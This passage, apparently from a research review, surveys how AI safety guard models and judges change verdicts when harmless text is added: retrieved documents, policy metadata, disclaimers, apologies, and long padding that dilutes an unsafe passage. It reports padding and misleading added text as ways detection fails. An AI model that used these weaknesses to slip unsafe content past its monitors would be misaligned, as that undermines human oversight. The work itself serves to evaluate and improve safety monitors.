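Changed verdicts on replies are also harder to interpret because the chat models used the documents to write the replies. A reply may refer to something that only makes sense alongside those documents, so giving them to the guard may help it interpret the reply, and some changed verdicts could be reasonable. The cleanest test on replies therefore gives the guard documents that the chat model never used.

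### One document or ten, relevant or random

The researchers ran that test as one of several controls. They first varied the number of documents from one to ten and kept the replies the same, so only the guard's input changed. More documents made little difference. On queries, the flip rate rose somewhat for Llama Guard 4, slightly for Llama Guard 2, and hardly at all for the other three. On replies, GPT-oss-20B changed 12.4% of its verdicts with one document and 15.5% with eight, while the other guards' rates rose by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Llama Guard 2 has no results for eight or ten documents because most of those messages were too long for its context window.

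Adding a single document together with the template causes most of the verdict flips. The bare query used for comparison has no template, so going from no documents to one also adds an instruction to answer from documents and a label above the passage. The study didn't test the template without documents, so it can't show how many flips the template causes by itself.

In the next control, the researchers replaced the five search results with five random Wikipedia passages, which were off-topic like the paragraph about lighthouses. They repeated the draw five times for each query. When the guards judged replies, the flip rate was only 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points lower with random passages than with search results for every guard except GPT-oss-120B. The average rate with search results was 8.4%, so most flips on replies don't depend on the documents being relevant or on the chat model having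 used them.

When the guards judged queries, random passages flipped fewer verdicts than relevant ones for Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-oss models, but more for Llama Guard 4 and slightly more for Llama Guard 2. The researchers conclude that relevant documents tend to flip more verdicts than random ones. That fits the results on replies, but on queries it holds for only three of the five guards.

The headline figures of 10.9% and 8.4% come from search results that nobody sorted by topic or checked for harm, so some of the passages may have been harmful. An and colleagues, who also ran BM25 on Wikipedia, had two models check the passages it found. In 5.3% of cases, at least one of the five passages contained a harmful answer to the question. Most of these cases concerned malware, where an article on a famous old virus could help someone write a new one. The share may differ in the study by She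 and colleagues, which used a later copy of Wikipedia and a different set of questions. But harmful passages can't explain the rise in misses, because they should make a guard more likely to return "unsafe", and most flips on harmful queries were to "safe".

The benchmark *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, September 2026) tested five chat models on harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, random safe documents, documents on the same topic that don't contain the answer, and documents that do. For a question about explosives, a random document might be the Wikipedia article "Arboretum" and an on-topic one "Blast wall". All five models gave the most unsafe replies when the documents contained the answer and the fewest when the documents were random. On-topic documents without the answer had little effect on most models but made Qwen 2.5 7B less safe.

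Random documents thus made the chat models safer but still changed some of the guards' verdicts. One likely reason is that chat models mostly fail to answer when told to work from irrelevant documents. Gemma 3 12B correctly answered 25.7% of the harmful questions without documents and 2.0% with random ones. A guard, however, must return a verdict whatever the documents contain. Testing guard models under the same four conditions would show how much of the 10.9% comes from each kind of text.

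The choice of search method mattered less. She and colleagues repeated the experiment with Contriever, which uses a neural network to match passages by meaning instead of by shared words. Most guards' verdicts flipped somewhat less often, and the guards' ranking by flip rate stayed roughly the same. The share of flips that were errors fell for GPT-oss-20B and rose for Llama Guard 4 on safe queries.

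The replies had a larger and less predictable effect. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 had their lowest flip rates on replies written by Gemma 7B, but GPT-oss-20B had its highest. Every guard flipped less often on replies that the chat models had written from random documents, perhaps because those replies are more obviously safe or unsafe. An operator who switches to a different chat model may therefore change how stable the guard's verdicts are.

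### Safe queries and the push towards "safe"

All the queries so far were harmful, so new misses could mean that the guards had become either more lenient or more erratic. To distinguish between the two, the researchers added documents to 1,569 safe queries. On average, the guards changed their verdicts on about 14% of these queries, mostly from a wrong "unsafe" to a correct "safe".

Harmless documents therefore made the guards worse on harmful queries and better on safe ones. According to She and colleagues, both results occur because harmless text pushes the verdict towards "safe". The effect resembles raising the threshold for "unsafe", except that the operator didn't choose to raise it and can't tell which queries it will affect.

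The safe queries provide the better evidence for this reading. On those queries, the researchers found that most flips were corrections from "unsafe" to "safe". If the documents flipped verdicts indiscriminately, a guard that starts out labeling most safe queries safe would mostly produce new false alarms. The harmful queries are weaker evidence because a guard labels most of them unsafe to begin with, so even indiscriminate flipping would mostly change "unsafe" to "safe".

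A push towards "safe" would also explain why the guards ranked differently on harmful and safe queries. Of the guards, Llama Guard 4 flipped most often on harmful queries and least often on safe ones. The two GPT-oss models had the fewest misses on harmful queries and the most false alarms on safe ones. The more false alarms a guard raises, the more verdicts a push towards "safe" can correct.

The safe queries came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard-1K, benchmarks of innocent questions that sound dangerous. Many of them probably lie close to the line between the two verdicts, where a small change in the input can flip the result. Ordinary questions about recipes or train times should flip much less often, so adding documents probably won't remove false alarms on the scale seen here.

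The verdicts on replies also show no clear push toward "safe" or "unsafe". Of the 200 flips the researchers labelled by hand, 93 went from "safe" to "unsafe" and 107 went the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time. The documents seem to add errors in both directions when guards judge replies.

### Unfamiliar input or distracting content?

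She and her colleagues suggest two causes. One is that guard models learn from ordinary conversations, so their verdicts become less reliable on a message full of encyclopedia passages, which looks different from anything in their training. The other is that the content of the documents distracts the guard from the request or reply it should be judging.

If unfamiliar input were the whole explanation, the documents' subject shouldn't matter, and there would be no obvious reason for errors to favour "safe". If the documents' content were the cause, the verdict should change with their subject, and a lot of peaceful text should make the whole message look more peaceful.

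The push towards "safe" on queries and the small drop in flips on replies when the documents were random therefore both support the explanation that content matters. But most of the flips on replies remained after the topic changed, as one would expect if the unfamiliar format caused many of them. Neither explanation fits the results for random passages on queries well, because neither predicts that Llama Guard 4 would flip more and Llama Guard 3 less.

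The added content could still be the cause even if ten documents do little more harm than one, because most of the dilution happens with the first document. An 80-character question makes up all of the input when it stands alone, about 7% of it after one 1,000-character passage, and under 1% after ten.

To test the effect of content, researchers need to keep the format fixed and change only the subject. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) describes such a test for models that rate online comments for toxicity. The researchers put the same short opening before each of 5,000 harmless comments, saying that someone had made the comment in a discussion about some topic, and varied only the speaker and the topic. Naming politics as the topic raised the false alarm rate more than naming the workplace, and naming Republicans raised it more than naming Democrats.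 Because the format and the comments stayed the same, unfamiliar input can't explain these differences.

The same approach would work for guard models and documents. Researchers could put each query into the template with no documents, with peaceful documents, with harmless documents on grim subjects such as the history of a war, and with meaningless strings of letters, keeping the last three the same length. If the empty template changed nearly as many verdicts as the full one, the format would be the cause. If peaceful documents pushed verdicts towards "safe" and grim ones towards "unsafe", the content would be the cause. Training a guard on messages with documents would not show which is the cause, because it could fix either problem. She and colleagues tried two remedies, more reasoning and an instruction to ignore the documents, but these brought only small improvements and don't identify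 the cause either.

### Newer guard models

No one appears to have repeated this experiment directly on the guard models released since. Two studies from 2026 come close. One of them, *LongGuard* (2026), covers 15 guards and mostly much longer inputs, and reports that detection of unsafe text already falls as the input grows from 250 to 500 tokens. That increase is about the length of one of She and colleagues' passages, so the damage from a single document is probably not limited to the five guards they tested.

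Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested whether guards that judge replies base their verdicts on the reply itself. They showed each guard 250 safe replies, each once after a safe request and once after an unsafe one. The guard should have called the reply safe both times. The table shows how much more often each guard called the same replies unsafe after the unsafe request.

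| Guard model | Rise in "unsafe" verdicts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 |

LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model, measures how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each predict the words of the reply, whereas the other guards predict the label directly.

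These figures involve unsafe requests rather than harmless context, so they are not comparable with She and colleagues' flip rates. They do show one way that documents could affect verdicts on replies. Most of these guards let the user's side of the conversation influence a verdict that should concern only the chatbot's side, and in a RAG system the documents are on the user's side. In both studies, Llama Guard 4 is also steadier than Llama Guard 3 when it judges replies.

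The request hardly affects NemoGuard's and ShieldGemma's verdicts on replies. Lek and colleagues attribute this to the guards' prompts, which use separate templates for judging requests and replies. ShieldGemma's stability is less impressive because versions of the model miss a great many unsafe replies, and a guard that seldom labels replies unsafe has few verdicts to change. But NemoGuard's average F1 score across six benchmarks was 83.2 out of 100, close to the best score of 84.9, so a guard can detect unsafe replies well even when the request hardly affects its verdicts. Nobody has yet tested whether retrieved documents affect NemoGuard's verdicts.

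## Do harmless additions to the policy or the reply change the verdict?

Besides retrieved documents, a safety judge also sees harmless additions to the policy or the reply. Benchmark maintainers may add a version number or a review date to the written policy, and chatbots often add disclaimers and polite closing lines to their replies. None of this should change a verdict, because it doesn't change what the policy forbids or the substance of the reply.

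### Version tags and dates in the policy

Weng and colleagues added such metadata to the policy that graders apply to agent transcripts. The policy listed six grounds for returning "unsafe", such as helping with fraud or sharing a user's data without authorisation. In their example, the rule is unchanged, but a note with a version number and a review date comes before it, and a log entry with an evaluator ID and a timestamp comes after it.

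Four graders each judged 200 transcripts from ASSEBench, a benchmark of agent behaviour with human safety labels. The table shows how many verdicts changed and in which direction.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by metadata | Noise floor (different set of transcripts) | Changes to "unsafe" | Changes to "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.5% | 6.8% | 16 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.7% | 7 | 0 |
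| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5% | 1.1% | 3 | 2 |

Subtracting the second column from the first gives only a rough estimate of the metadata's effect. The noise floors come from a mixture of ASSEBench and R-Judge, a second benchmark with shorter transcripts, while the metadata test used only ASSEBench. According to Weng and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini was noisier on R-Judge. Its noise floor on ASSEBench is therefore probably below 6.8%, so the metadata's effect is probably larger than the 3.7 percentage points that subtraction gives. For Gemini 3 Flash, noise alone would produce about two changes, so the five observed are too few to show that the metadata had an effect.

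The direction of DeepSeek-V3.2's changes suggests that the metadata had an effect, although their number does not. DeepSeek changed ten verdicts in 200 transcripts, about as many as a noise floor of 5.0% would produce, but nine of the ten went from "safe" to "unsafe". If both directions were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Added text can shift verdicts toward "unsafe" without changing the count if it also makes some doubtful verdicts more consistent. The splits for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are about as unlikely. Across all four judges, 35 of the 43 changes went to "unsafe".

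The comparison with fair coins is imperfect because Weng and colleagues use the majority of three plain runs as the reference verdict, so noise need not change verdicts equally often in both directions. If a judge returns "unsafe" for a transcript in 20% of runs, noise alone will produce about twice as many changes from "safe" to "unsafe" as the reverse. Some of DeepSeek's lopsided split could therefore be noise if the transcripts it was unsure about mostly leaned towards "safe". Comparing one more plain run with the same majority would show how much of the split is noise.

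Most of the changes were on transcripts whose human labels agree. ASSEBench has two human labels for each transcript, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a transcript clear when the two labels agree and ambiguous when they differ. Of the 43 changes, 29 were on the 150 clear transcripts and 14 on the 50 ambiguous ones, but the rate was somewhat higher on ambiguous transcripts (7.0% against 4.8%).

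The researchers suggest that official-looking details make the policy seem stricter. If so, harmless text doesn't always affect safety judges in the same way. She et al. found that documents placed around a harmful query pushed guard models towards "safe", whereas metadata in the policy pushed graders towards "unsafe". The two experiments used different judges and different items, so this comparison is only suggestive. A direct test of the researchers' explanation would replace the metadata with unofficial text of the same length, such as a sentence about lighthouses. If the verdicts still moved towards "unsafe", the official tone would not be the reason.

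### Text around an unchanged reply

Zhou and colleagues left the policy unchanged and added text to the reply. They took 600 replies, half harmful and half refusals, from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attempts to make chatbots produce harmful answers. They placed one of nine fixed texts before or after a reply, without changing the reply itself. Six of the texts were meant to make harmful replies sound safe, and three were meant to make refusals sound dangerous.

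Five of the nine texts change only the tone, for example with a disclaimer or a moral reminder. They comment on the reply, so they are less clearly irrelevant than a paragraph about lighthouses, but they add no information about the reply's content. The other four also add a new claim, which may be false.

The eight judges were a simple keyword filter, GPT-4o-mini with two grading prompts, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen-Plus, Claude Haiku 4.5, and two guard models, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Changing only the tone had little effect on most of them. The tone-only texts turned 2.1% of correct verdicts into errors for GPT-4o-mini with the more general grading prompt, 1.7% for Llama Guard 4, and at most 0.6% for every other language-model judge.

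The two larger figures are several times the noise floors of 0.5% and 0.3%. The researchers measured the floor for Llama Guard 4 by rerunning replies with the text already added, because they couldn't rerun the plain replies on the service they used.

The most effective tone-only text changed 14 of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on harmful replies (4.8%) from "unsafe" to "safe". Without the text, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on each of those 14 replies had been consistent, so noise is unlikely to explain the changes. The evidence that the text pushes verdicts towards "safe" is weaker. Five other harmful replies moved from "safe" to "unsafe", and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 5 would occur by chance about 6% of the time, even before allowing for the number of texts tested. Zhou and colleagues therefore call the tone-only results suggestive.

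The same text also made GPT-4o-mini less consistent. When it judged each input three times, its verdicts differed for 0.5% of the plain replies and 3.3% of the replies with the text. So a noise floor measured only on plain items can be too low for items with added text. Still, taking the majority of the three verdicts reduced the flip rate only from 4.8% to 4.5%, so most of these errors were stable across repeated judgments.

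Some of the texts had the opposite of the intended effect. Two texts meant to make harmful replies sound safe each led Claude Haiku 4.5 to correct ten misses without adding any. Another led Llama Guard 4 to correct 16. Zhou and colleagues report a flip rate of 0% for all three cases because they count only correct verdicts that become wrong, so an operator who looked only at that rate would not see these changes.

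None of the nine texts measurably changed the verdicts of one guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Its highest flip rate was 1.2%, about three replies, which is too few to distinguish from its noise floor of 1.5% (1.0% when converted to pairs of runs).

This steadiness may not extend to other kinds of added text. OpenAI built the guard on its GPT-oss models, and one of these, GPT-oss-20B, was the least steady guard at judging replies when She et al. added documents. DeepSeek-Chat's results are less informative because its flips can't be distinguished from random variation in its verdicts.

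The texts that made a new claim changed about three times as many verdicts as the tone-only texts on two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, although a different grading prompt removed most of the largest effect. Such text can mislead a judge about what it is judging, so these results belong with those on deliberate attacks.

Two annotators checked a sample of 145 items and found that the added text never changed the content of the reply. They confirmed 90 of 100 changed verdicts as errors by the judge and traced the other ten to wrong labels in the benchmark. About half of the changed verdicts came from the keyword filter, so the check is weaker evidence about language models than it first appears. The replies also came from older chatbots such as GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, and about 60% of them broke off mid-sentence.

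### Style and apologies

Rewriting a whole reply can have a much larger effect than adding a disclaimer. When Eiras and colleagues had replies rewritten as stories, the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose by 0.24 and ShieldGemma's by 0.20.

Other styles reduced accuracy less. When the replies were rewritten in a formal news style, the HarmBench classifier missed 12 unsafe replies instead of 6, but the other three judges' results changed little. When the replies were rewritten as bullet points, each judge got one or two more of the 100 replies right.

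In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) studied judges that compare the safety of two replies. The researchers tested 11 general-purpose models as judges, using replies to 576 prompts on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. In one test, the two replies were identical except that one began with an apology for not being able to help. Both were equally safe, so the correct verdict was a tie.

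Nine of the 11 judges clearly favoured the version with the apology. GPT-4 Turbo chose it almost every time, giving it a net advantage of 97 percentage points. Command R favoured the version without the apology by 49 points, while the larger Command R Plus showed almost no preference.

The effect was far smaller when the replies really differed. In a second test, each pair came from two different chatbots, and the researchers added the apology to every reply from one of them. This changed that chatbot's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Mistral Large had favoured the apology by 39 points in the first test, but the win rates it gave moved by only one point in the second. An apology apparently matters most when little else separates the replies.

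Judges may have learnt to associate apologies with safe replies because chatbots often apologise when they refuse dangerous requests. But an association with refusals is not enough to predict which phrases will influence a judge, because refusals also often end with an offer to help with something else, and adding such an offer changed win rates by no more than two points. The extra length of the reply can't explain the preference for apologies, because longer wording with the same meaning had a similarly small effect.

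### Do judges respond to changes that matter?

To check that the judges weren't ignoring the policy, Weng and colleagues also wrote a strict and a lenient version of it, which should lead to different verdicts. Both versions cover the same six kinds of behaviour. For example, under the strict version, an agent may share user data only with a recipient the user has explicitly authorised. Under the lenient version, sharing is unsafe only if the user clearly did not authorise the recipient or if significant harm results. The judge must also choose "unsafe" when in doubt under the strict policy, but lean towards "safe" under the lenient one.

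The researchers compared this switch with rewordings that kept the policy's meaning but changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewording preserved six features of the policy, including what it covered and how serious a violation had to be. The last column of the table gives the excess flip rate for these rewordings, measured on a larger mix of transcripts.

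| Judge | Strict to lenient: all verdicts changed | Clear transcripts | Ambiguous transcripts | Same meaning, reworded: excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 58.7% | 70.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | not reported | not reported | −0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% | 3.6% |

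The judges do use the policy. Of the 516 verdicts that changed when the policy became more lenient, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should.

The judges changed between 30% and 68% of their verdicts on the clear transcripts, where the human label is the same under a strict and a lenient standard. They changed only a somewhat larger share on the ambiguous transcripts, where the human label depends on the standard. The two policies in the experiment are not the standards that the annotators used, so some changes on clear transcripts may be right. But the pattern is what one would expect if the judges became more lenient in general, largely regardless of whether the new wording was relevant to the case.

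#### Rewording without a change of meaning

Switching the policy from strict to lenient had several times the effect of a rewording, even for Gemini 3 Flash, so for that change the table doesn't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". The conclusion fits smaller changes of meaning better. When the researchers softened "must not" to "should avoid", the excess flip rate for the four smaller judges ranged from −2.5% to 6.1%, about the same as for rewordings with no change of meaning. Part of the reason may be that some of the softer versions changed too little. Annotators found that 30% of the rewrites meant to shift the policy slightly kept all six features.

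Of the three equivalent rewordings, moving the exceptions had the largest effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with excess flip rates of 9.1% and 6.4%. For example, this rewording changed a rule against sharing private information without authorisation into a statement that sharing is acceptable with authorisation and a violation without it. The new order may draw more attention to the authorisation, but the rule still forbids the same behaviour.

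In one case, an agent republished the content of a public-health article in a blog post. Both human labels were "safe", and DeepSeek-V3.2 returned "safe" in all three plain runs. It also returned "safe" when the researchers changed only the policy's sentence structure. When they replaced words in the policy with synonyms, it returned "unsafe", saying that the agent had not checked for permission to use copyrighted material. It also returned "unsafe" when they put the policy's exceptions first. Someone who read only one of these rationales could not tell that the policy's wording had changed the verdict.

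GPT-5.6-sol, the largest judge in the study, did better. Equivalent rewordings changed its verdicts no more often than plain reruns did, so there is little reason to think the wording caused those changes. All 118 of its changes after the switch to the lenient policy went in the expected direction. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, because 31% of its flips were on clear transcripts with equivalent rewordings. This is weak evidence of fragility. Two thirds of the ASSEBench transcripts in this part of the study were clear and three of the five kinds of rewording were equivalent, so random flips would put 40% in that group.

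GPT-5.6-sol's good result may depend on the policy, since the researchers tested it only with the main one. GPT-5.4-mini also looked steady under the main policy, with an excess of 1.1%, but under a second policy its excess was 6.1%, the highest of the four smaller judges. Claude Haiku 4.5's excess fell from 3.6% to 0.5% between the same two policies. The researchers reported no metadata test for GPT-5.6-sol, so it is unclear whether version tags would affect its verdicts.

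#### Policies and context that conflict with training

Judges that readily become more lenient may not as readily apply a new definition of what is unsafe. Alloula and colleagues tested this with 13 judges, three of them trained specifically for safety. The original policy covered five subjects, including misinformation, self-harm and sexual content. One variant defined every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another defined any mention of any of the five subjects as unsafe, including a question about where to find help for self-harm.

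On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average. Removing the original policy made almost no difference to their accuracy. These results suggest that the judges mostly applied a standard they had learnt in training, which happened to resemble the original policy.

Most of the judges could follow unfamiliar rules that didn't compete with that standard. When told to call any mention of a ball sport unsafe, they were more than 95% accurate on a set of texts about sports and other harmless subjects. Two of the three specialised judges, Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, did considerably worse.

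The researchers then repeated the two safety variants without the words "safe" and "unsafe", asking the judges to sort prompts into category 1 and category 2 under the same rules. The judges responded more than twice as strongly to the new definitions. Accuracy was higher in eight of ten comparisons but fell from 68% to 49% in one, so a judge that changes more verdicts is not necessarily applying the new rules correctly.

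These findings seem to conflict with the large response to the strict and lenient policies. The difference may arise because Weng and colleagues told judges what to do in doubtful cases, and a judge can follow that instruction without changing which subjects it treats as dangerous. The response may also have been larger because they compared two opposite policies, while Alloula and colleagues compared each variant with an ordinary policy. Testing the strict and lenient policies without the instructions for doubtful cases would show how much of the response those instructions cause.

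Judges similarly resisted changing their verdicts when given notes explaining a prompt. Alloula and colleagues found that judges changed their verdicts about twice as often on prompts with new slang or recent events as on the multilingual prompts, whose subjects were probably more familiar to them. Verdicts also changed more often when a prompt contained rare words. In one prompt, "learn Chinese" was sports slang for telling a player that he might end up in a Chinese league. A note explained this, but no judge changed its verdict. This may not be an error, since the prompt seems harmless with either meaning, and other unchanged verdicts may also be correct. The altered policies provide better evidence of resistance because the researchers knew how many verdicts should change.

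The judges that changed the most verdicts after relevant notes also tended to change the most after irrelevant ones. Nemotron Safety Guard changed its verdicts most often in all four of the researchers' comparisons, which tested both kinds of note on two sets of prompts. An operator who picks a judge because it responds to new information may therefore get one whose verdicts also change more often after irrelevant text.

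## Is it length, dilution or position that makes guard models fail?

Padding, meaning harmless text added mainly to make an input longer, changes three things at once. It lengthens the input, dilutes the unsafe passage by making it a smaller share of the input, and may move the passage much further from either end. For example, a 200-token unsafe passage in the middle of a 1,000-token input makes up 20% of the input and has 400 tokens on each side. In the middle of a 20,000-token input, it makes up only 1% and has 9,900 tokens on each side.

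If a guard model catches the passage in the short input and misses it in the long one, any of these changes could be the reason. To tell them apart, researchers have to change one and hold the others constant. Moving the 200 tokens from the middle to the start changes only the position. Replacing padding with unsafe text until 4,000 of the 20,000 tokens are unsafe restores the 20% share at the greater length.

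### The SafetyNIAH benchmark

*LongGuard* introduces the Safety Needle-in-a-Haystack test, or SafetyNIAH. Each item hides a needle, a short request or reply already labelled safe or unsafe, in a haystack of harmless text. The guard should give the whole input the needle's label.

The needles come from 17 public safety benchmarks and the haystacks from English Wikipedia. The researchers cut the articles into chunks of up to 2,048 characters, ran several guards on every chunk, and discarded any chunk that at least one guard labeled unsafe. This keeps the padding harmless, but it also selects text that guards are especially likely to label safe, so ordinary Wikipedia text might shift verdicts towards "safe" a little less.

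The researchers controlled three variables:

- **Length:** eight steps, doubling from 256 words to 32,768.
- **Position:** the start, the end, or one of three points in between.
- **Type of surrounding text:** random chunks, or chunks that a search by meaning matched to the needle.

In the main condition, Benign-Fill, harmless text surrounds one piece of unsafe text (the needle), so the share of unsafe text shrinks as the input grows. The control, Needle-Repeat, fills the entire input with copies of the needle, so the input grows without diluting the unsafe text.

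Benign-Fill has 30,400 inputs built from about 15,200 needles, each used once with random text and once with related text. Each needle therefore appears at only one length and one position, so comparisons between lengths involve different groups of needles. With about 1,100 unsafe needles per length, chance should cause differences of only a few percentage points.

### Detection by length

The 15 guards in the paper are 13 models, two of which are counted twice. Those two, both versions of Qwen3Guard, have a third label, "controversial", which the researchers treated as unsafe in one scoring and safe in the other. The table uses the scores that treat it as unsafe. Detection is the share of unsafe needles that a guard labelled unsafe, or 100% minus the miss rate.

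| Guard model | Detection at 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False alarms, 256 → 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% | 19% → 20% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% | 33% → 22% |
| GuardReasoner | 88% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 45% | 19% → 11% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 88% | 85% | 80% | 63% | 33% | 15% → 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83% | 78% | 70% | 50% | 32% | 11% → 5% |
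| NemotronGuard V2 | 64% | 47% | 17% | 22% | 25% | 8% → 15% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 85% | 80% | 69% | 28% | 18% | 22% → 5% |
| NemotronGuard V3 | 78% | 69% | 37% | 14% | 17% | 14% → 46% |
| Nemotron Reasoning | 77% | 60% | 24% | 20% | 15% | 11% → 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% | 8% → 2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% | 7% | 7% → 1% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0% | 16% → 43% |
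| ShieldGemma | 41% | 22% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 4% → 0% |
| Average | 76% | 64% | 45% | 33% | 25% | 14% → 14% |

The average guard caught three quarters of the unsafe needles in the shortest inputs and one quarter in the longest. Scores on short text are a poor guide to which guards will still work on long text. WildGuard beat gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at 256 words, but at 4,096 words it caught only 14% of the unsafe needles, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 81%.

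The average false alarm rate barely changed, and *LongGuard* concludes that long inputs mainly weaken the detection of unsafe text. But only nine of the 13 models raised fewer false alarms on the longest inputs, while the other four raised more. Those four are the models that often failed to produce a readable verdict, with WildGuard failing on 40% of the longest inputs and NemotronGuard V3 on 36%. The researchers counted an unreadable verdict as a miss if the needle was unsafe and as a false alarm if it was safe. An operator who blocks any input without a readable verdict would therefore have fewer misses than the table suggests.

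For the nine models that kept answering properly, padding shifted verdicts on both safe and unsafe needles towards "safe". She et al. found the same shift when they added a few documents to users' queries. The needle still had some influence, however, as Llama Guard 3 flagged unsafe needles about eight times as often as safe ones at both 256 and 32,768 words.

### Position and type of surrounding text

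For inputs of the same length, guards did better when the needle was at the start or end than when it was at one of the three middle positions. For requests, this gap grew from 7 percentage points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. For replies, it grew from almost nothing to 18 points.

Guards caught unsafe content in replies most often when it came at the start, and did about as badly when it came at the end as in the middle. Detection of unsafe requests was good at both ends up to 16,384 words, but at 32,768 words detection at the end dropped from 55% to 31%. The researchers suggest that guards look for instructions at both ends of a user's message but judge a reply mainly by how it begins.

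Position mattered more for some guards than for others. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, the gap between positions was 44 points for Nemotron Reasoning and 38 for both GuardReasoner and YuFeng-XGuard. It was small for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and PolyGuard, which did well at every position, and for WildGuard and ShieldGemma, which missed nearly everything regardless of position.

The topic of the padding had a smaller effect. Averaged over the guards, detection was 2 to 4 points higher with related text than with random text. *LongGuard* attributes this to priming, where text on the same subject keeps the guard sensitive to the risk. Text near a dangerous subject might instead make guards slightly more likely to flag any input, in which case related text should also raise false alarms on safe needles.

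The genre of the surrounding text mattered more. In a smaller test, the researchers put the same 800 needles into real chatbot conversations, program code and Chinese Wikipedia text, and ran six of the guards on them. At 32,768 words, detection was 27% in conversations, 39% in Chinese text and 49% in code. Needles may be harder to detect in conversations because conversations look most like the text the needles came from.

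### Repeating the unsafe passage

When copies of the needle filled the input, detection still fell with length, from 85.4% to 67.5%. It fell by 18 points, compared with 51 points with harmless padding. *LongGuard* attributes the 33-point difference to dilution and concludes that dilution is the main cause of the failure.

The comparison somewhat overstates dilution, because an input made of repeated needles always has one at the start and one at the end, which also removes the effect of position. The position results allow a rough correction. At 32,768 words, detection was 17 points higher for needles at the ends than for needles in the middle. If the five positions were equally common, putting every needle at an end would have raised average detection by three fifths of that, or about 10 points. The same calculation at 256 words gives about 2 points. Position would then explain the difference,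 about 8 of the 51 points lost, while length would explain 18 and dilution the remaining 25. Dilution is still the largest of the three, but its share of the loss falls from two thirds to about half.

This split assumes that the effects add up, but they may not. For example, position matters more in longer inputs. Guards also don't normally receive text that repeats one passage hundreds of times, and the repetition could make the text look more or less dangerous. A cleaner control would fix the length at, say, 20,000 tokens and vary how many different unsafe passages the text contains.

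*LongGuard* also reports that detection falls steadily as the needle's share of the input falls. For requests, detection was 74% when the needle made up more than half of the words and 32% when it made up less than 0.5%. The inputs with the smallest shares were also the longest, so this correlation doesn't show that dilution caused the drop. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) varied length, share and position for general-purpose models, and also lists dilution and position among the causes of failure.

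### What happens inside the model

A language model passes information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. Each of its many attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Tokens with larger weights contribute more to what the model computes next. Because the total is fixed, any weight given to added tokens is unavailable to the needle.

Suppose a head gives each needle token ten times the weight of a padding token. With n needle tokens and m padding tokens, the needle receives

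share of attention = 10n / (10n + m)

A 200-token needle gets 71% of the head's attention in an input of 1,000 tokens and 9% in an input of 20,000, although the head is just as selective in both.

*LongGuard* traces the failure through three steps in six guards: Llama Guard 3, NemotronGuard V2 and V3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard-Gen and YuFeng-XGuard.

1. **Attention.** The researchers added up the attention that the last token of the input, where the model produces its verdict, gives to the needle. Between 256 and 32,768 words it fell to between a third and a fifth of its former level. Most of what the needle lost went to the padding and not to the guard's instructions.
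2. **Score.** A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The researchers measured margin = logit("unsafe") − logit("safe"). A margin of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1 for "unsafe", and a negative margin means that "safe" is more likely. The average margin on unsafe needles shrank in all six guards.
3. **Verdict.** Once the margin drops below zero, the guard returns "safe".

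Attention to the needle fell much less than the needle's share of the input. The longest inputs are 128 times as long as the shortest, so a needle of the same size makes up 1/128 as large a share of them, but the attention it received fell by only two thirds to four fifths. The guards still give the needle disproportionate attention, but apparently not enough to prevent failures.

When the needle was repeated, attention to it rose and the margin did not shrink consistently. The rise in attention is weak evidence, because without padding nearly all of the text is needle. The lack of a consistent drop in the margin is more informative, because it suggests that much of the 18-point loss in the control condition came from guards outside these six.

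#### Correlation and intervention

To link the three steps, the researchers compared average attention, average margin and detection rate across 48 combinations of guard and length. After they corrected for length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, and 0.83 between margin and detection. They say this is consistent with their account but does not prove cause. The 48 points come from only six guards, so consistent differences between guards could produce part of the correlations.

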